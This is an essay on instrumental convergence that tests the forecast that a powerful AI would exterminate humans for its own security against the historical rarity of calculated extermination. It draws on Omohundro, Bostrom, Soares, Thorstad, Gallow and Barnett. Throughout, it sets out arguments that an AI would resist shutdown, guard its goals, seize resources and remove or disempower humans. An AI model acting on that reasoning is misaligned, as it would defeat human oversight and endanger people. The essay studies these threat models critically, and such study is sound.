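# Instrumental convergence and the rarity of purely instrumental extermination among humans

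## The forecast, the objection and the terms

Instrumental convergence is the thesis that agents with very different final goals have reason to pursue the same instrumental goals, such as survival, resources and freedom from interference. An agent wants a final goal for its own sake, and an instrumental goal only because it helps the agent reach a final goal. The thesis comes from the study of advanced artificial intelligence. Some people who worry about AI use it to forecast that a powerful enough AI, with almost any final goal, would kill humanity because living humans might one day get in its way.

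Skeptics argue from history that people and states also have goals and enemies, and that some have had the power to wipe their enemies out but have seldom done so on calculation alone. Defenders of the forecast reply that practical disadvantages, norms and emotions held people back, and that few of these would restrain an AI that cared nothing for human lives. Others argue that calculated mass killing was never rare, which would make the skeptics' historical premise false.

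### Instrumental convergence

Hardly anyone wants to file a tax return for its own sake. A painter and a man saving up for a boat both file because trouble with the tax office would get in the way of the painting and the boat. Painting is the painter's final goal, and filing is an instrumental one. Filing is also convergent, meaning that people with very different final goals all end up doing it. An observer could therefore predict that someone will file without knowing their ambitions. In *The Superintelligent Will*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2012) uses tax returns to make the point that an instrumental goal need not come with an inner urge, since nobody feels a drive to file.

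Bostrom was building on the work of Stephen Omohundro, who did speak of drives. Omohundro (2007), in *The Basic AI Drives*, argued that sufficiently advanced AI systems of any design will tend to improve themselves, protect their goals from modification, protect themselves from harm and acquire resources, unless someone explicitly counteracts these tendencies. His standard example is a robot whose only goal is to play chess. Omohundro (2009), in *AGI-08 Talk*, explains that the robot can't play chess once it is switched off, so by its own standard being switched off is about the worst thing that could happen, and it will act to prevent that. It also has reason to guard its goal, since a robot with some other goal would play less chess, and to take over more computers, since more computing power makes for better chess. It would do all this even though its designers did not program the behavior.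 The argument does not apply to a few contrived goals, such as turning oneself off, but Omohundro thinks they are irrelevant to most real systems.

Most later writers quote Bostrom's version of the thesis. He argued that some instrumental goals would raise an agent's chances of reaching its final goal, for a wide range of final goals and situations, and so many intelligent agents are likely to pursue them. He listed five of these convergent goals: self-preservation, keeping one's present final goals, better cognition, better technology, and resources. He paired this with what he called the orthogonality thesis, that more or less any level of intelligence can go with more or less any final goal. Orthogonality matters for the forecast because without it one could hope that a very intelligent machine would come to value human welfare simply by being intelligent.

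Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, gives a precise meaning to "a wide range" of final goals. He represents an agent's final goals as a utility function, which gives each of *n* possible outcomes a number between 0 and 1, so every possible set of final goals is a point in an *n*-dimensional cube. An instrumental goal is convergent if an agent whose final goals were drawn at random from this cube, without favouring any outcome over another, would more likely than not have reason to pursue it. Tarsney shows that power is convergent on several definitions of power. He also shows that in many situations nobody could rank an agent's options by power without knowing what the agent wants, which limits how useful the thesis is for prediction. It is more useful for predicting the behaviour of agents with a good chance of gaining absolute or near-absolute power, which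 are the agents the forecast is about.

Saying that an AI "wants" something here implies nothing about its feelings. According to Clark (2026), in *The Veto Variable*, the instrumental convergence thesis requires that the system's behaviour be close to what would maximize some objective and that the system reason competently about its situation. The system need not be malicious or conscious. The thesis is still in use. For example, *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) gives it as one reason to expect AI systems to accumulate power.

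### The forecast in its security form

Bostrom argued in his conclusion that an AI whose final goal was to calculate the digits of pi would have reason, in many situations, to "eliminate potential threats to itself and its goal system", and he added in a footnote that human beings might be such threats. The obvious threat is that humans could switch the AI off. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) argues that an AI with a strong goal of preserving itself would first end its dependence on humans, then prevent them from disabling it, and in the extreme case eliminate them, which would guarantee that they posed no further threat.

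People with an off switch may not be much of a danger to a vastly superior machine, though. Nate Soares, a longtime advocate of the forecast, argues in *But why would the AI kill us?* that humans who have just built one superintelligence could build another if the first left them alone. Humanity might stand no chance against the first machine, but the second machine might. To Soares, killing everyone seems easier than protecting all of the AI's infrastructure against whatever humans build next, or watching them all closely enough to stop them, though others dispute this. On this account, humans are dangerous mostly because of what they could build, so even a defenceless population would be a threat as long as it kept its computers and engineers.

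The forecast concerns an AI that can already maintain itself without people, or will wait until it can. AI Impacts, a research group, points out that an AI that still relied on people to run power stations and make its chips would destroy itself by killing them; its processors alone wear out in five to seven years.

Security is only one of the reasons people expect a powerful AI to kill. Soares puts the demand for energy first. Living things contain usable energy, the sun contains far more, and an AI that surrounded the sun with energy collectors would freeze the Earth whether or not anyone on it was a threat. Such deaths would be a by-product of industry or of taking resources. Soares compares this to what happened to horses, which nobody feared but whose numbers fell sharply once people had cars.

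In Redwood Research's *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover*, Ryan Greenblatt gives a rough estimate for each of these causes, while warning that the subject is very speculative. If AI systems take over, meaning that they seize effectively all power against the will of humans, he puts the chance of human extinction at about 25%. Industrial expansion accounts for 15 percentage points of this. In the cases where industrial expansion has not already caused extinction, he estimates a 5% chance that killing to win the takeover or to hold on to power afterwards does so, though he expects about a quarter of all people to die from such killing in those cases. The small remainder comes from AI systems that actively want humans dead.

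The record of how people have treated groups they feared bears on the security form of the forecast, but very little on whether an AI would let the oceans boil. On Greenblatt's figures, which are guesses, most of the extinction risk would remain even if a skeptic refuted the security form outright.

### The objection

In numbered form the objection is this:

1. If security alone gave goal-driven agents strong reason to kill possible threats, powerful people and states would often exterminate on that ground.
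2. They seldom do.
3. So security alone seldom leads to extermination.
4. So the forecast that an AI would exterminate humans for the sake of its own security is overstated.

The objection starts from a claim that defenders of convergence accept. Omohundro (2016), in *The Basic AI Drives in One Sentence*, applies his drives to any system trying to accomplish something, and his examples include biological minds, committees and companies. If the thesis is about agents in general, we can check it against several thousand years of records of humans and their organisations. Forecasters call a set of past cases like this a reference class and often start from one when they have little else to go on. Freitas-Groff (2023), in *AGI Catastrophe and Takeover*, collected reference classes for AI catastrophe for that reason, while granting that superhuman AI is in a real sense unprecedented.

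The argument is weakest in the step from the third line to the fourth. If "security alone seldom leads to extermination" is a claim about humans, it is fairly safe, but it adds almost nothing to the second line and doesn't cover AI. A claim about all goal-driven agents would support the conclusion, but only if humans are a fair sample of such agents. The first line has a related gap, because a strong reason can lose to a stronger one. A ruler who spares a dangerous minority may have had strong security reasons to kill it and stronger reasons not to. The objector has to show either that the security reason was weak in itself or that whatever outweighed it in humans would also outweigh it in an AI.

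The conclusion is also modest. "Overstated" leaves room for a forecast that is still alarming.

### Four claims of rising strength

People who argue about instrumental convergence often have different claims in mind. Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, a critic of the whole line of argument, distinguishes three of them, and the dispute about extermination needs a fourth. Put in terms of threats, they are:

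- Removing a threat is useful to agents with almost any goal.
- Such agents will try to remove it.
- They will take all power in order to do so.
- They will kill the people who pose the threat instead of subduing them.

Clark's paper states the bare claim of usefulness most clearly. If an AI would achieve 100 units of its goal when left alone, but there is a one-in-ten chance that humans shut it down before it achieves anything, it can expect 90 units. Human power to intervene therefore reduces the expected total by 10 units, whether the units are paperclips or digits of pi. Clark excludes an agent that is unsure of its goal or expects to make mistakes, because such an agent may value human correction. The argument is hard to deny, but it doesn't by itself show what the AI will do.

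Whether agents will act on the advantage depends on what else they care about. Thorstad says money would serve many of his goals, but he would not rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also values other people's welfare and the rule of law. The claim about taking all power is stronger still, since many agents want more power but very few try for total and permanent control. Thorstad holds that the leading arguments do not establish that claim.

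Even if an AI took over successfully, it would not follow that it would kill humans. Tarsney lists both wiping humans out and enslaving them among the ways an AI might secure its power, and either might remove the threat they pose. Clark argues that an AI might remove the humans who can override it, comply with them, make itself indispensable to them or influence them, and that the choice depends on how much it would have to give up for each. In invented figures, if killing would recover all 10 of the lost units but use up 4, and some form of control would recover 8 but use up 1, the AI would gain more by leaving people alive. Bostrom similarly cautioned in 2012 that one can predict that a superintelligence will pursue the convergent goals, but not the specific actions it will take to pursue them.

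The objection mainly concerns this last claim. Human history gives no reason to doubt that removing threats is useful or that powerful people try to do it. Rulers have repeatedly disarmed, jailed, deported and conquered the people they feared, but they seem to have exterminated them much less often. If that pattern carried over to AI, extermination would be less likely, but takeover might be no less likely than before. Humans could survive and still lose control over their own future. Many of the people who worry about AI regard this disempowerment as a catastrophe in itself.

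### Terms

*Mass killing* is the intentional killing of many noncombatants. Scholars who count such events use thresholds for "many" that range from 1,000 to 50,000 deaths, so a figure for how often mass killing happens means little without its threshold. *Extermination* is mass killing that aims to leave no viable remnant of the group. A massacre meant to frighten the survivors into obedience is not extermination, however large it is.

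A *security motive* is the wish to remove a group because of what it might do later, rather than out of hatred, revenge or doctrine. *Purely instrumental killing* is killing chosen only as a means, which the killer would give up if an easier means worked as well. An example is an officer who shoots his prisoners because he has no one to guard them, but who would have marched them to a camp if one had been within reach. Few real cases will be that clear, since people who kill for security usually hate their victims too, or learn to. A skeptic who sets a strict enough standard of purity therefore makes calculated extermination rare by definition. The second line of the objection is then true, but it is little help in understanding what fear and power lead to.

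An *indifferent agent* is one whose final goals give no weight, for or against, to human lives. It would keep humans alive while they were useful and kill them once that took fewer resources than keeping them alive, which is why a defender of the forecast needs to assume that AI would be indifferent. Soares says explicitly that his argument covers only an indifferent AI, and that one has to argue separately that real systems would be indifferent. He believes they would be. *Resources for Chapter 5*, part of the online companion to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, his book with Eliezer Yudkowsky, says that AI is unlikely to care about people even a small amount. A *restraint* is anything that keeps an agent from killing when it has the power and a reason to do so, whether that is a guilty conscience or a fear of reprisals.

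The strength of the objection depends on how rare purely instrumental extermination has been among those with the power to carry it out, and on why it was rare. The record is much more reassuring if killing seldom benefited the killers, since the same might hold for an AI, than if pity and shame were the main restraints. The objection also depends on whether killing would be the AI's easiest way to be safe, and whether the AI would be indifferent to human lives.

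## The skeptical case: people who could exterminate their enemies seldom do

No single author has written a standard version of the skeptical argument. The economist Garett Jones probably came closest, in a handful of tweets. According to *AGI and war*, a reply to Jones, he argued that enormous gaps in power already exist and the powerful mostly find it better to trade with the weak than to destroy them, so an even wider gap need not lead to destruction either. Anyone who wants a fuller version has to assemble it from scholarship on genocide, philosophical criticism of instrumental convergence and the economics of war, whose authors were mostly not responding to each other.

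The philosophy and the economics suggest two reasons why strong groups have mostly let weak and troublesome ones live. People don't do many of the things that would be useful to them, and killing usually serves them less well than some kind of settlement. Someone who predicts that a powerful AI will exterminate humanity to be safe therefore needs to explain what makes the AI different.

### The historical record

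In *Why Not Kill Them All?* (2010), the historical sociologist Chirot and the psychologist McCauley ask what stops a group that has another at its mercy from killing everyone in it. They find that people have killed whole categories of other people on every continent and in every century, but that genocide is much less common than the imbalances of power that make it possible, and that most conflicts, including wars, never became genocidal. Benjamin Valentino, a political scientist who has also written a study of mass killing, praised Chirot and McCauley for showing how rare genocide is compared with the "innumerable motives and opportunities" for violence between groups.

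The claim that people who could exterminate their enemies seldom do compares the number of opportunities with the number of exterminations, without counting either. Nobody has a list of all the occasions on which one group could have exterminated another, and many of those occasions would tell us little. A large country next to a small and harmless one, for example, has the power to exterminate it but no reason to. Shaw (2007), in *Review of Chirot and McCauley, Why Not Kill Them All?*, makes the related complaint that war in its classic form is a conflict between states or armed organisations, so the idea of treating a whole civilian population as the enemy need not arise. In such wars the threat was an army, and once it surrendered there was little security reason to kill anyone.

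In much of the record, then, people who could have exterminated their enemies had no motive that needed restraining. That helps the skeptic a little, since it suggests that power does not produce the motive by itself. But it is weak evidence about agents that do have the motive, and according to the forecast an AI would have it, because any surviving human society might build a rival machine.

Chirot and McCauley sort the killings that did happen by four motives, filling out an older scheme by Frank Chalk and Kurt Jonassohn:

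- Convenience: the killers think that eliminating the people in their way is the most efficient means to what they want.
- Revenge.
- Fear that the enemy will strike back unless it is totally destroyed.
- Fear of pollution: the belief that a group contaminates the world just by existing, so that normal life is impossible while any of it remains. Hitler believed this about Jews, and the Khmer Rouge about the Vietnamese and any Cambodians they thought infected by Vietnamese ideas.

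Killing for convenience is purely instrumental almost by definition. *Dark Impulses or Rational Calculation?* (Adelman 2007), a hostile review of the book, calls it "calculated instrumental opportunity". Chirot and McCauley say it has happened "occasionally", in ancient and modern times. They include forcible removal in this category along with extermination, and mention the expulsions in Yugoslavia in the 1990s and Darfur in the early 2000s. Large removals have always killed many people. Still, killers who only want the land can stop once the people have gone, as we would expect them to if the violence was only a means.

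Revenge is different, because the avenger wants the victims to suffer and no easier route to some further goal would satisfy him. People who fear pollution expect a catastrophe unless they kill, so their killing looks more like calculation than revenge does. But a purely instrumental killer would accept an easier means if one worked, and these people believe none could, because they see the group's existence as the danger.

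Fear of attack is harder to classify. It also matters most, because it is the human counterpart of the motive that the forecast ascribes to AI. Chirot and McCauley hold that the Ottoman leaders who began the Armenian genocide really believed that the Armenians threatened the survival of the empire, and even of an independent Turkish state, and acted for this reason, whether or not the threat was real. Taken at face value, that is a security motive. But Chirot and McCauley allow that such reasoning may rest on false information and prejudice. A frightened leader may also stop looking for milder remedies sooner than a calm one would. To call the killing purely instrumental, we would have to know whether the leaders would have accepted another arrangement that made them equally safe, and the records seldom show this.

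Motives can also be mixed. Adelman cites the book's account of the Herero, whom imperial Germany massacred in southwest Africa for a combination of convenience, revenge and fear of retaliation. He also quotes its remark that hatred explains the conduct of leaders better than that of their followers, which conflicts with the picture of calculating leaders directing a hateful mob. A skeptic who excludes every case involving hatred will therefore find few instrumental exterminations, while an opponent who includes every case in which leaders feared the victims will find many.

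Chirot and McCauley write that conflicts descend to "the worst levels of slaughter" when a group fears that the enemy's survival might endanger its own. This should worry the skeptic, because extermination could be rare among the powerful in general but much less rare among those who were both powerful and afraid. They attribute the overall rarity of extermination to the losses that genocidal conflict brings and to intermarriage, codes of honour, trade and other customs that limit violence. That explanation does not help the skeptic much either, because if these customs were needed, people must often have had reasons to kill that they would otherwise have acted on.

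### From useful to done

Philosophers have challenged an earlier step in the forecast, the inference from what would help an agent to what the agent will do. Thorstad distinguishes three claims. Goal Realization is the claim that pursuing certain things would help agents achieve their goals, Goal Pursuit is the claim that agents will pursue those things, and Catastrophic Goal Pursuit is the claim that they will do so far enough to disempower humanity permanently. Bostrom infers Goal Pursuit from Goal Realization when he states the convergence thesis, and Thorstad finds many later writers doing the same, but the argument for catastrophe requires Catastrophic Goal Pursuit.

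He argues that the inference fails because Goal Realization is about goals and Goal Pursuit is about agents, and an agent usually has several goals. *The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (2026) similarly objects that convergence scenarios tend to depict a unitary optimizer whose one overriding goal determines all its instrumental ones.

In an example with invented numbers, the money from robbing a bank would be worth 10 to Thorstad across all his projects, but he would lose 50 in things he values for their own sake, so he would not rob it. He admits that he sometimes bends his scruples, but he would not abandon them even for a great gain.

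Thorstad assumes that he could get away with the robbery, so only his scruples count against it. Without them the robbery is worth 10 and he should go ahead. The example therefore gives no reassurance about an agent without scruples, and Thorstad does not claim that it does. He says the forecaster must show that AI systems would care so little about the consequences that they would accept humanity's disempowerment in order to gain power. He thinks nobody has shown this, partly because language models already display a good deal of moral understanding.

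His remark that very few people seek total control over humanity needs qualification. He says the rest of us don't seek it because we expect to fail and because most of us find world domination rather unappealing. An AI that expected to succeed would lack the first reason, and the second depends on human tastes, which an AI may not share. Most people have also never commanded an army. Those who have were often unusually ambitious, but even they rarely came close to absolute power, the situation in which Tarsney found instrumental convergence most useful for prediction.

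Thorstad uses a last human example to answer an argument from counting. Alexander Turner and colleagues proved in 2021 that, in a certain sense of "most", most ways of assigning value to outcomes favour keeping one's options open. Being switched off closes every option, so most agents with such values would avoid it. In one of Thorstad's illustrations, an agent can be in any of eight states. It values being shut down at 3 and each of the other states at 2 or less, so it chooses shutdown. Most ways of rearranging the same eight values among the states produce an agent that would rather stay on. One might infer that the first agent's preference is a fluke and that the agents we build will probably prefer to stay on.

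Thorstad replies with the example of an old lady who needs help crossing the street. He values helping her at 1 and robbing her at −100. If those numbers were swapped, he would rob her. If the options also include blackmailing her at −150 and murdering her at −500, the great majority of rearrangements would make him a criminal of some kind. This does not make him any more likely to hurt her, because neither his genes nor his upbringing set his values by shuffling numbers.

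So human decency is not a fluke, but it does have causes. The example is evidence about AI only if training can make a machine roughly as decent as birth and upbringing made Thorstad. He thinks training can do enough, because a superintelligence would need far less than perfect moral learning to conclude that shutting itself down is better than disempowering humanity.

His second objection to the counting is a case where the single "off" state is replaced with a large set of harmless states, in which the agent counts sheep, for example, and can move around freely but never leave. By Turner's method, most agents would now go in and stay there. If they really would, adding such states would be an easy fix for the danger. If a clever agent would instead see that counting sheep forever is not much different from being off, then the number of states is a poor guide to what agents will do. Even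 if an agent does resist shutdown, that gives it no reason to disempower humanity unless it thinks it must do so to prevent the shutdown.

### Goals drawn at random

Thorstad does not dispute that power is useful. Gallow, in *Instrumental Divergence*, goes further and asks whether an agent has any general reason to seek safety. He grants the forecasters' pessimistic assumption that, without careful design, we should treat a superintelligence's desires as a random draw from all possible desires. He then works out what such an agent, whom he calls Sia, would probably choose.

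Sia's desires are a function *D* that gives a number to every way the world might turn out. Gallow draws the numbers under three conditions. Each outcome has the same expected value, a number is as likely to fall a given distance above that value as below it, and learning how much Sia likes some outcomes tells us nothing about how much she likes the others. Sia then chooses the act with the highest expected utility, which for an act *A* is

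Σ *D*(*W*) · *P*ₐ(*W*),

summed over all outcomes *W*, where *P*ₐ(*W*) is the probability of *W* if she does *A*.

If Sia has two options and her desires are random, she is equally likely to prefer either one, even if one would make her much safer. We therefore can't predict her choice better than chance.

With three or more acts to choose from, a slight bias can appear. Suppose that the value of each outcome follows a normal distribution with standard deviation σ. Our uncertainty about Sia's expected utility for *A* then has a standard deviation of σ√(Σ*P*ₐ(*W*)²). This is σ for an act with one certain outcome, but only σ/2 for an act with four equally likely outcomes, because good and bad outcomes tend to average out. The act with the wider spread is more likely to have either the highest or the lowest expected utility. Sia therefore leans slightly towards acts that leave less to chance.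 In Gallow's illustration, the chances of her choosing each of three acts are about 38, 33 and 29 percent.

Gallow finds two more biases when decisions unfold over several steps. Sia will tend to prefer choices that allow her more choices later, and in many situations she will tend to keep her present desires. Keeping one's desires is on Bostrom's list of convergent goals, but Gallow finds no general bias towards anything else on it, including survival. Even goal preservation is disputed, since *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence* argues that instrumental rationality does not require it.

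An agent who wants more choices doesn't necessarily want to stay alive. Gallow's example is a game of Russian roulette. At each turn, Sia can take a safe option, which keeps her alive and ends the game, or pull the trigger, with a one-in-six chance of death, and face the same choice again if she survives. Only one plan starts with the safe option, while many start with pulling the trigger. If Sia chooses a whole plan at the start and her desires are random, she will probably pull the trigger.

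Gallow thinks each bias could point either towards or away from exterminating humans. A world without people might be more predictable, but an attempt to get rid of them might not be, since its outcome would depend heavily on how they responded. Such a world might also contain fewer choices, because other agents force decisions on us. Humans might threaten Sia's desires in some ways and serve them in others. Even a bias towards extermination would not make extermination likely. Someone who picks a number between one and a billion is more likely to say 500,000,000 than 456,034, but is very unlikely to say either.

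Gallow's argument weakens the security reason less than it seems to. It shows that random desires supply no general reason to survive, but an agent with a particular goal may still have one. Omohundro's chess robot violates Gallow's third condition, because once we know that it likes one future full of chess, we know a good deal about how much it likes the others. Being switched off is bad for it in almost any situation. By contrast, Gallow describes an agent that wants only to bring you a quart of milk as soon as possible. Acquiring resources or advanced technology would only delay that agent.

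So the strength of the security reason depends on what the agent wants. This weakens any argument that infers danger from ignorance of an AI's goals alone, and Gallow concludes that we need empirical work on what future systems will desire, if they desire anything. It does little to weaken an argument based on evidence that AI systems will have open-ended goals about the future of the world.

Human history cannot test Gallow's result, because human desires are not random. Nearly everyone wants to stay alive, both for its own sake and to pursue other projects. A skeptic could argue that if people have two reasons to fear their enemies, and still seldom exterminate them, a machine with at most one of those reasons should be less dangerous. But people also have reasons for mercy that a machine might lack, and nobody knows which difference matters more.

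Gallow gives his own human example, which differs from the bank robbery in that scruples play no part. Being a billionaire would help him pursue his ends, but he is very unlikely to try to become one, because it would take time he values more than the wealth and he might well fail. Any agent with other uses for its effort faces costs like these, so they could restrain an indifferent AI too. Some people have told Gallow that a superintelligence would find such costs trivial. He replies that a cost is something an agent doesn't want, so calling the costs low already assumes something about the agent's desires.

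### The price of war

Matthew Barnett, later of the AI start-up Mechanize, argued solely on grounds of cost that AI systems would sooner compromise with humans than go to war with them. He was taking part in a 2024 online discussion of *The argument for near term human disempowerment through AI*, a paper by the philosopher Leonard Dung. Barnett cited a view that he says many social scientists hold, that fighting is usually more expensive, riskier and more wasteful than trading if both sides are rational, know enough about each other and can negotiate.

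The skeptical case does not depend on shared values. A standard simple model in economics assumes that strangers care nothing about each other's goals. Economists have extended it to firms, countries and alliances, and it still rarely predicts war as the normal state. People who think AI is an exception usually point to its alien goals or its superior power. Barnett replies that the models' assumptions already allow for both.

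Barnett supports his argument with two hypothetical cases. In one, genetically engineered humans become much smarter than everyone else and evolve into a different subspecies. In the other, human minds running on computers form a civilisation vastly more powerful than the biological one. He asks whether these groups would try to disempower ordinary humans or would trade and compromise with them. Most people he has asked expect compromise. When he asks why AI should be different, they say that the engineered humans and the emulated minds would share our values. Barnett replies that in the economic models, peace depends on the costs of war rather than on shared values.

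That may be true of the models but not of the people he asked. They may expect emulated humans to be merciful simply because they are human, in which case their answers don't support the economic argument. Both of his cases increase power greatly but leave human nature mostly unchanged, so they can't separate the effect of cost from the effect of conscience.

The comment Barnett was answering describes a case that comes closer to doing so, a human agent who is unified, powerful enough, and wholly indifferent to everyone else's freedom and welfare. The commenter thought this agent would plausibly try to take control of humanity, possibly to the point of extinction, but found the outcome hard to predict if the agent was less unified or less indifferent. Barnett's engineered humans and emulated minds would probably be less unified and less indifferent than this agent.

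Wei Dai, another participant, objected that economists have not settled what causes wars, and that without empathy people would presumably fight even more. Barnett replied that people presumably had empathy in 1500 too, when war was more common, so empathy can't explain why the present is more peaceful. He suggested wealth and trade as possible explanations, without much confidence in either. His answer is a good one about the change since 1500, but it doesn't show how many wars people without empathy would have fought in either period.

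Still, the argument that extermination is wasteful has an advantage over the argument from scruples, because an agent can avoid waste without caring about anyone. The security reason for extermination remains as strong as before, but even an indifferent AI might weigh the waste against it. However, the weaker side must have something to offer or some way to make a fight damaging to the stronger side.

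*AGI and war* makes this point with the United States and Mexico. The United States could perhaps occupy Mexico or kill its whole population, but what remained would not be worth the trouble. Most of the value of production now goes to human labour, people are hard to control, and the United States would lose an important trading partner. The paper argues that artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that can do almost any work a human can, would remove this reason for the powerful to spare the weak, because it would make labour cheap. Natural resources would then be the valuable part of the country, and they are much easier to steal than people's work.

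Barnett's models also describe parties that can choose between fighting and making a deal. Many victims of extermination were minorities with no state or army, and their killers did not need a treaty with them. War between France and Germany is wasteful, but that is little evidence about how wasteful it is to massacre people who cannot fight back.

Even parties that could gain from peace may fail to get it. Salib and Goldstein (2025), in *Today's AIs Aren't Paperclip Maximizers. That Doesn't Mean They're Not Risky*, accept much of Gallow's criticism, but they expect fairly human-like AI systems to compete with humans for scarce resources, with incentives both to cooperate and to dominate by violence. Whether the two sides cooperated or fought would depend on what each expected the other to do. In a law review article, Salib and Goldstein (2026) argue that present law would probably leave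 them in a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by permanently disempowering the other, whatever the other does, although both would be better off at peace. *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?* applies an economic model of war and finds that two standard causes of war, poor information and promises that neither side can trust, are especially likely between humans and AI. Both papers treat the parties as rational, as Barnett does, and neither expects peace by default.

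## The reply: what restrains people would not restrain an indifferent agent

Defenders of the forecast can accept that extermination has been rare but deny that this is reassuring. An AI with the same reasons to kill could behave very differently from us if it lacked what held us back.

Defenders of this reply can cite Chirot and McCauley, who think human history would be "far more tragic" without the customs that limit violence. Their chapter on why limited war is more common than genocide discusses the losses genocidal conflict causes, marriage between groups, codes of war, trade, and doubt about one's own moral certainties. The reply works to the extent that an indifferent agent would lack these restraints.

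### Sorting the restraints

Each restraint is a fear of loss, a norm against killing, an emotion such as pity, affection or revulsion at bloodshed, or some mixture of these. Killers can lose things they value whatever they think of their victims. People keep the norms because others punish those who break them or because they have come to believe in them. An indifferent agent has no such feelings for humans and believes in no norm that protects them, but it can still lose things it wants. It would therefore have reason to follow a norm only while somebody could punish it for breaking it.

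The most obvious drawback of extermination is that the victims fight back, and people who expect to die even if they surrender have every reason to fight to the end. The killer also loses whatever the victims would have produced. William the Conqueror, as Chirot and McCauley describe him, had no strong ethnic prejudice against the English and just wanted to rule them. In 1069 he ordered Yorkshire cleared to break the resistance of its lords. Two decades later, even after some resettlement, the region had only a fifth of the population density of its neighbours. In more submissive regions he let the peasants live, because he could tax them and use their labour.

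Retaliation would deter an indifferent agent only while humans could hurt it, and the loss of human labour would deter it only while it had no better workers. Killing humans would always take some effort, but that effort might be small for a much stronger agent.

Medieval knights had practical reasons to follow the norms in their code of war. In *The Age of Chivalry*, the historian Robert Stacey explains that a knight was not supposed to kill another knight if he could capture him for ransom instead, but could massacre armed peasants and townsmen at will. Special courts enforced the code, and most of their cases concerned the division of plunder and ransoms. Knights also recognised war without quarter, which they announced by flying a red banner. They fought this way against Muslims in Spain and the Holy Land but rarely against other Christians, because it was too dangerous for everyone involved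 and not very profitable.

So the code mostly protected men who could pay, or who might one day be the captors. The church also tried to protect the clergy, women, children and the poor, with little success. Honour had some influence too. In 1066 William punished one of his own knights for striking King Harold's corpse, even though Harold could no longer reciprocate. But an indifferent agent would have no sense of honour. It would keep a code like this while others could capture or hurt it, and would have no reason to keep it afterwards.

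Marriage between groups restrains violence mainly through affection and family loyalty, though in-laws can also be useful allies. Chirot and McCauley describe it as a way of making the enemy part of the family. An AI will have no in-laws, so this would never restrain it. However, it is unclear how much intermarriage restrains people. Howard Adelman, in *Dark Impulses or Rational Calculation?*, dismisses as a tautology the claim that more intermarriage would have prevented genocide. Chirot and McCauley point out that Hutus and Tutsis had intermarried for four centuries before the Rwandan genocide of 1994.

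Moral doubt is partly doubt about whether anyone has the right to condemn a whole people, and that doubt would not restrain an indifferent agent. But a ruler may also doubt whether the people he fears are dangerous, and an AI could have the same doubt about humans. Killing is irreversible, so an AI that expected to learn more would have some reason to wait if waiting was safe, though this would protect humans only until the AI decided whether they were dangerous.

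An aversion to killing, which Chirot and McCauley discuss in a different chapter, may restrain people more than any of these. They think it is part of human psychology, along with the anger and fear that lead to killing. A leader who lacks this aversion still needs many other people to do the killing, and most of them have it. According to Adelman's summary of the book, the authorities overcome it with comradeship, training, appeals to duty, and fear of the consequences of refusing. An AI would have the same problem if it depended on human helpers, but not if it commanded machines. The conduct of ruthless rulers is therefore an imperfect guide to what an indifferent agent would do.

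The reviewer Mark Welch thinks that Chirot and McCauley ultimately answer the question in their title, why not kill them all, by saying that our enemies are like us. An AI might not see people as like itself. One reader of Soares's essay *But why would the AI kill us?* suggested that it might spare them anyway, because an AI trained on human culture could come to respect the boundaries of other beings in general. It would then leave humans alone without being fond of them, as it would a species of intelligent octopus. Such an AI would not be indifferent in the sense used here, since its goals would count against killing people. The suggestion is therefore a reason to doubt that AI will be indifferent, but it doesn't affect the claim about what an indifferent AI would do.

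### Cows and horses

The skeptics' economic argument relies most on trade, which would restrain even an indifferent agent as long as humans had something to offer. Soares uses an imagined dialogue about farm animals to discuss how long that would last.

The skeptic in the exchange says that humans are far more powerful than cows but have not killed them all. Soares answers that this is largely because we don't yet know how to turn the material in a cow into something more useful to us than a cow. People are trying to grow meat in laboratories, and if they succeed, the number of cows may collapse, as the number of horses did after the invention of the car. An AI would likewise stop trading with humans once it could rearrange their atoms into a better trading partner, or into a machine that did the work without payment.

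The skeptic then points out that there are still plenty of horses. Soares agrees that they remain after losing their economic use because some humans enjoy having them around, and thinks this supports his side. If we could make an AI care about humans in the same way, it would not kill us, but he thinks we don't know how to do that.

The exchange separates two reasons why the strong keep the weak alive, usefulness and affection, and shows that usefulness can disappear suddenly. It has some weaknesses as an analogy for extermination. The number of horses can fall because their owners breed fewer of them. Horses were also never a threat to anyone's rule, so their fate is better evidence about creatures that are no longer needed than about creatures that are feared. A skeptic could add that little affection was required, since most people never think about horses and the minority who like them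 were enough to keep the species going.

Paul Christiano, a pioneer of training AI from human feedback, argued this last point in a reply to Soares. He guessed that an AI would gain only between a billionth and a trillionth more resources by killing humanity. With so little to gain, even a very slight preference for or against human survival would decide whether the AI killed us. A trillionth of humanity's resources is about $100 a year, and Christiano noted that human societies spend much more than that on things like sparing people they mostly don't care about and respecting gods they are fairly sure don't exist. He still thought that an AI takeover had about an even chance of killing billions of people, mostly for other reasons, such as conflict among AI systems.

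Soares replied that he had been discussing an AI that did not care at all. He thinks it would be almost as hard to make an AI care a tiny bit as to make it share our values fully. He considers it moderately likely that an AI would care slightly about something resembling humans, but he expects it would then build a version it liked better instead of keeping the original humans.

### How much rarity should change anyone's mind

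The defenders say that history is weak evidence about how an indifferent agent would behave, just as watching dogs on leads is weak evidence about whether dogs chase squirrels. The people we have observed were nearly always restrained by some combination of pity and the threat of retaliation, punishment or lost labour, and the agent may face almost none of these restraints.

Bayes' theorem, the standard rule for revising a belief in the light of evidence, shows how much difference this makes. All the figures here are illustrative. Suppose that someone is undecided between two explanations of human history. Either security gives the powerful a strong reason to exterminate but restraints usually outweigh it, or the security reason is weak to begin with. She gives each explanation a 50% chance. She would expect extermination to be rare with a probability of 95% if the reason is weak, and 80%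 if it is strong but outweighed. She then learns that extermination has in fact been rare. Her belief in the strong reason becomes

(0.5 × 0.80) / (0.5 × 0.80 + 0.5 × 0.95) = 0.40 / 0.875 ≈ 0.46.

It has fallen from 50% to about 46%, which is hardly a refutation. The fall is small because she expected rarity on either explanation. If we keep the 95% fixed and change the 80%, the result can be very different:

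| Chance that extermination is rare if the security reason is strong | Belief in the strong reason after learning that it is rare |
|---|---|
| 95% | 50% |
| 80% | 46% |
| 50% | 34% |
| 20% | 17% |
| 5% | 5% |

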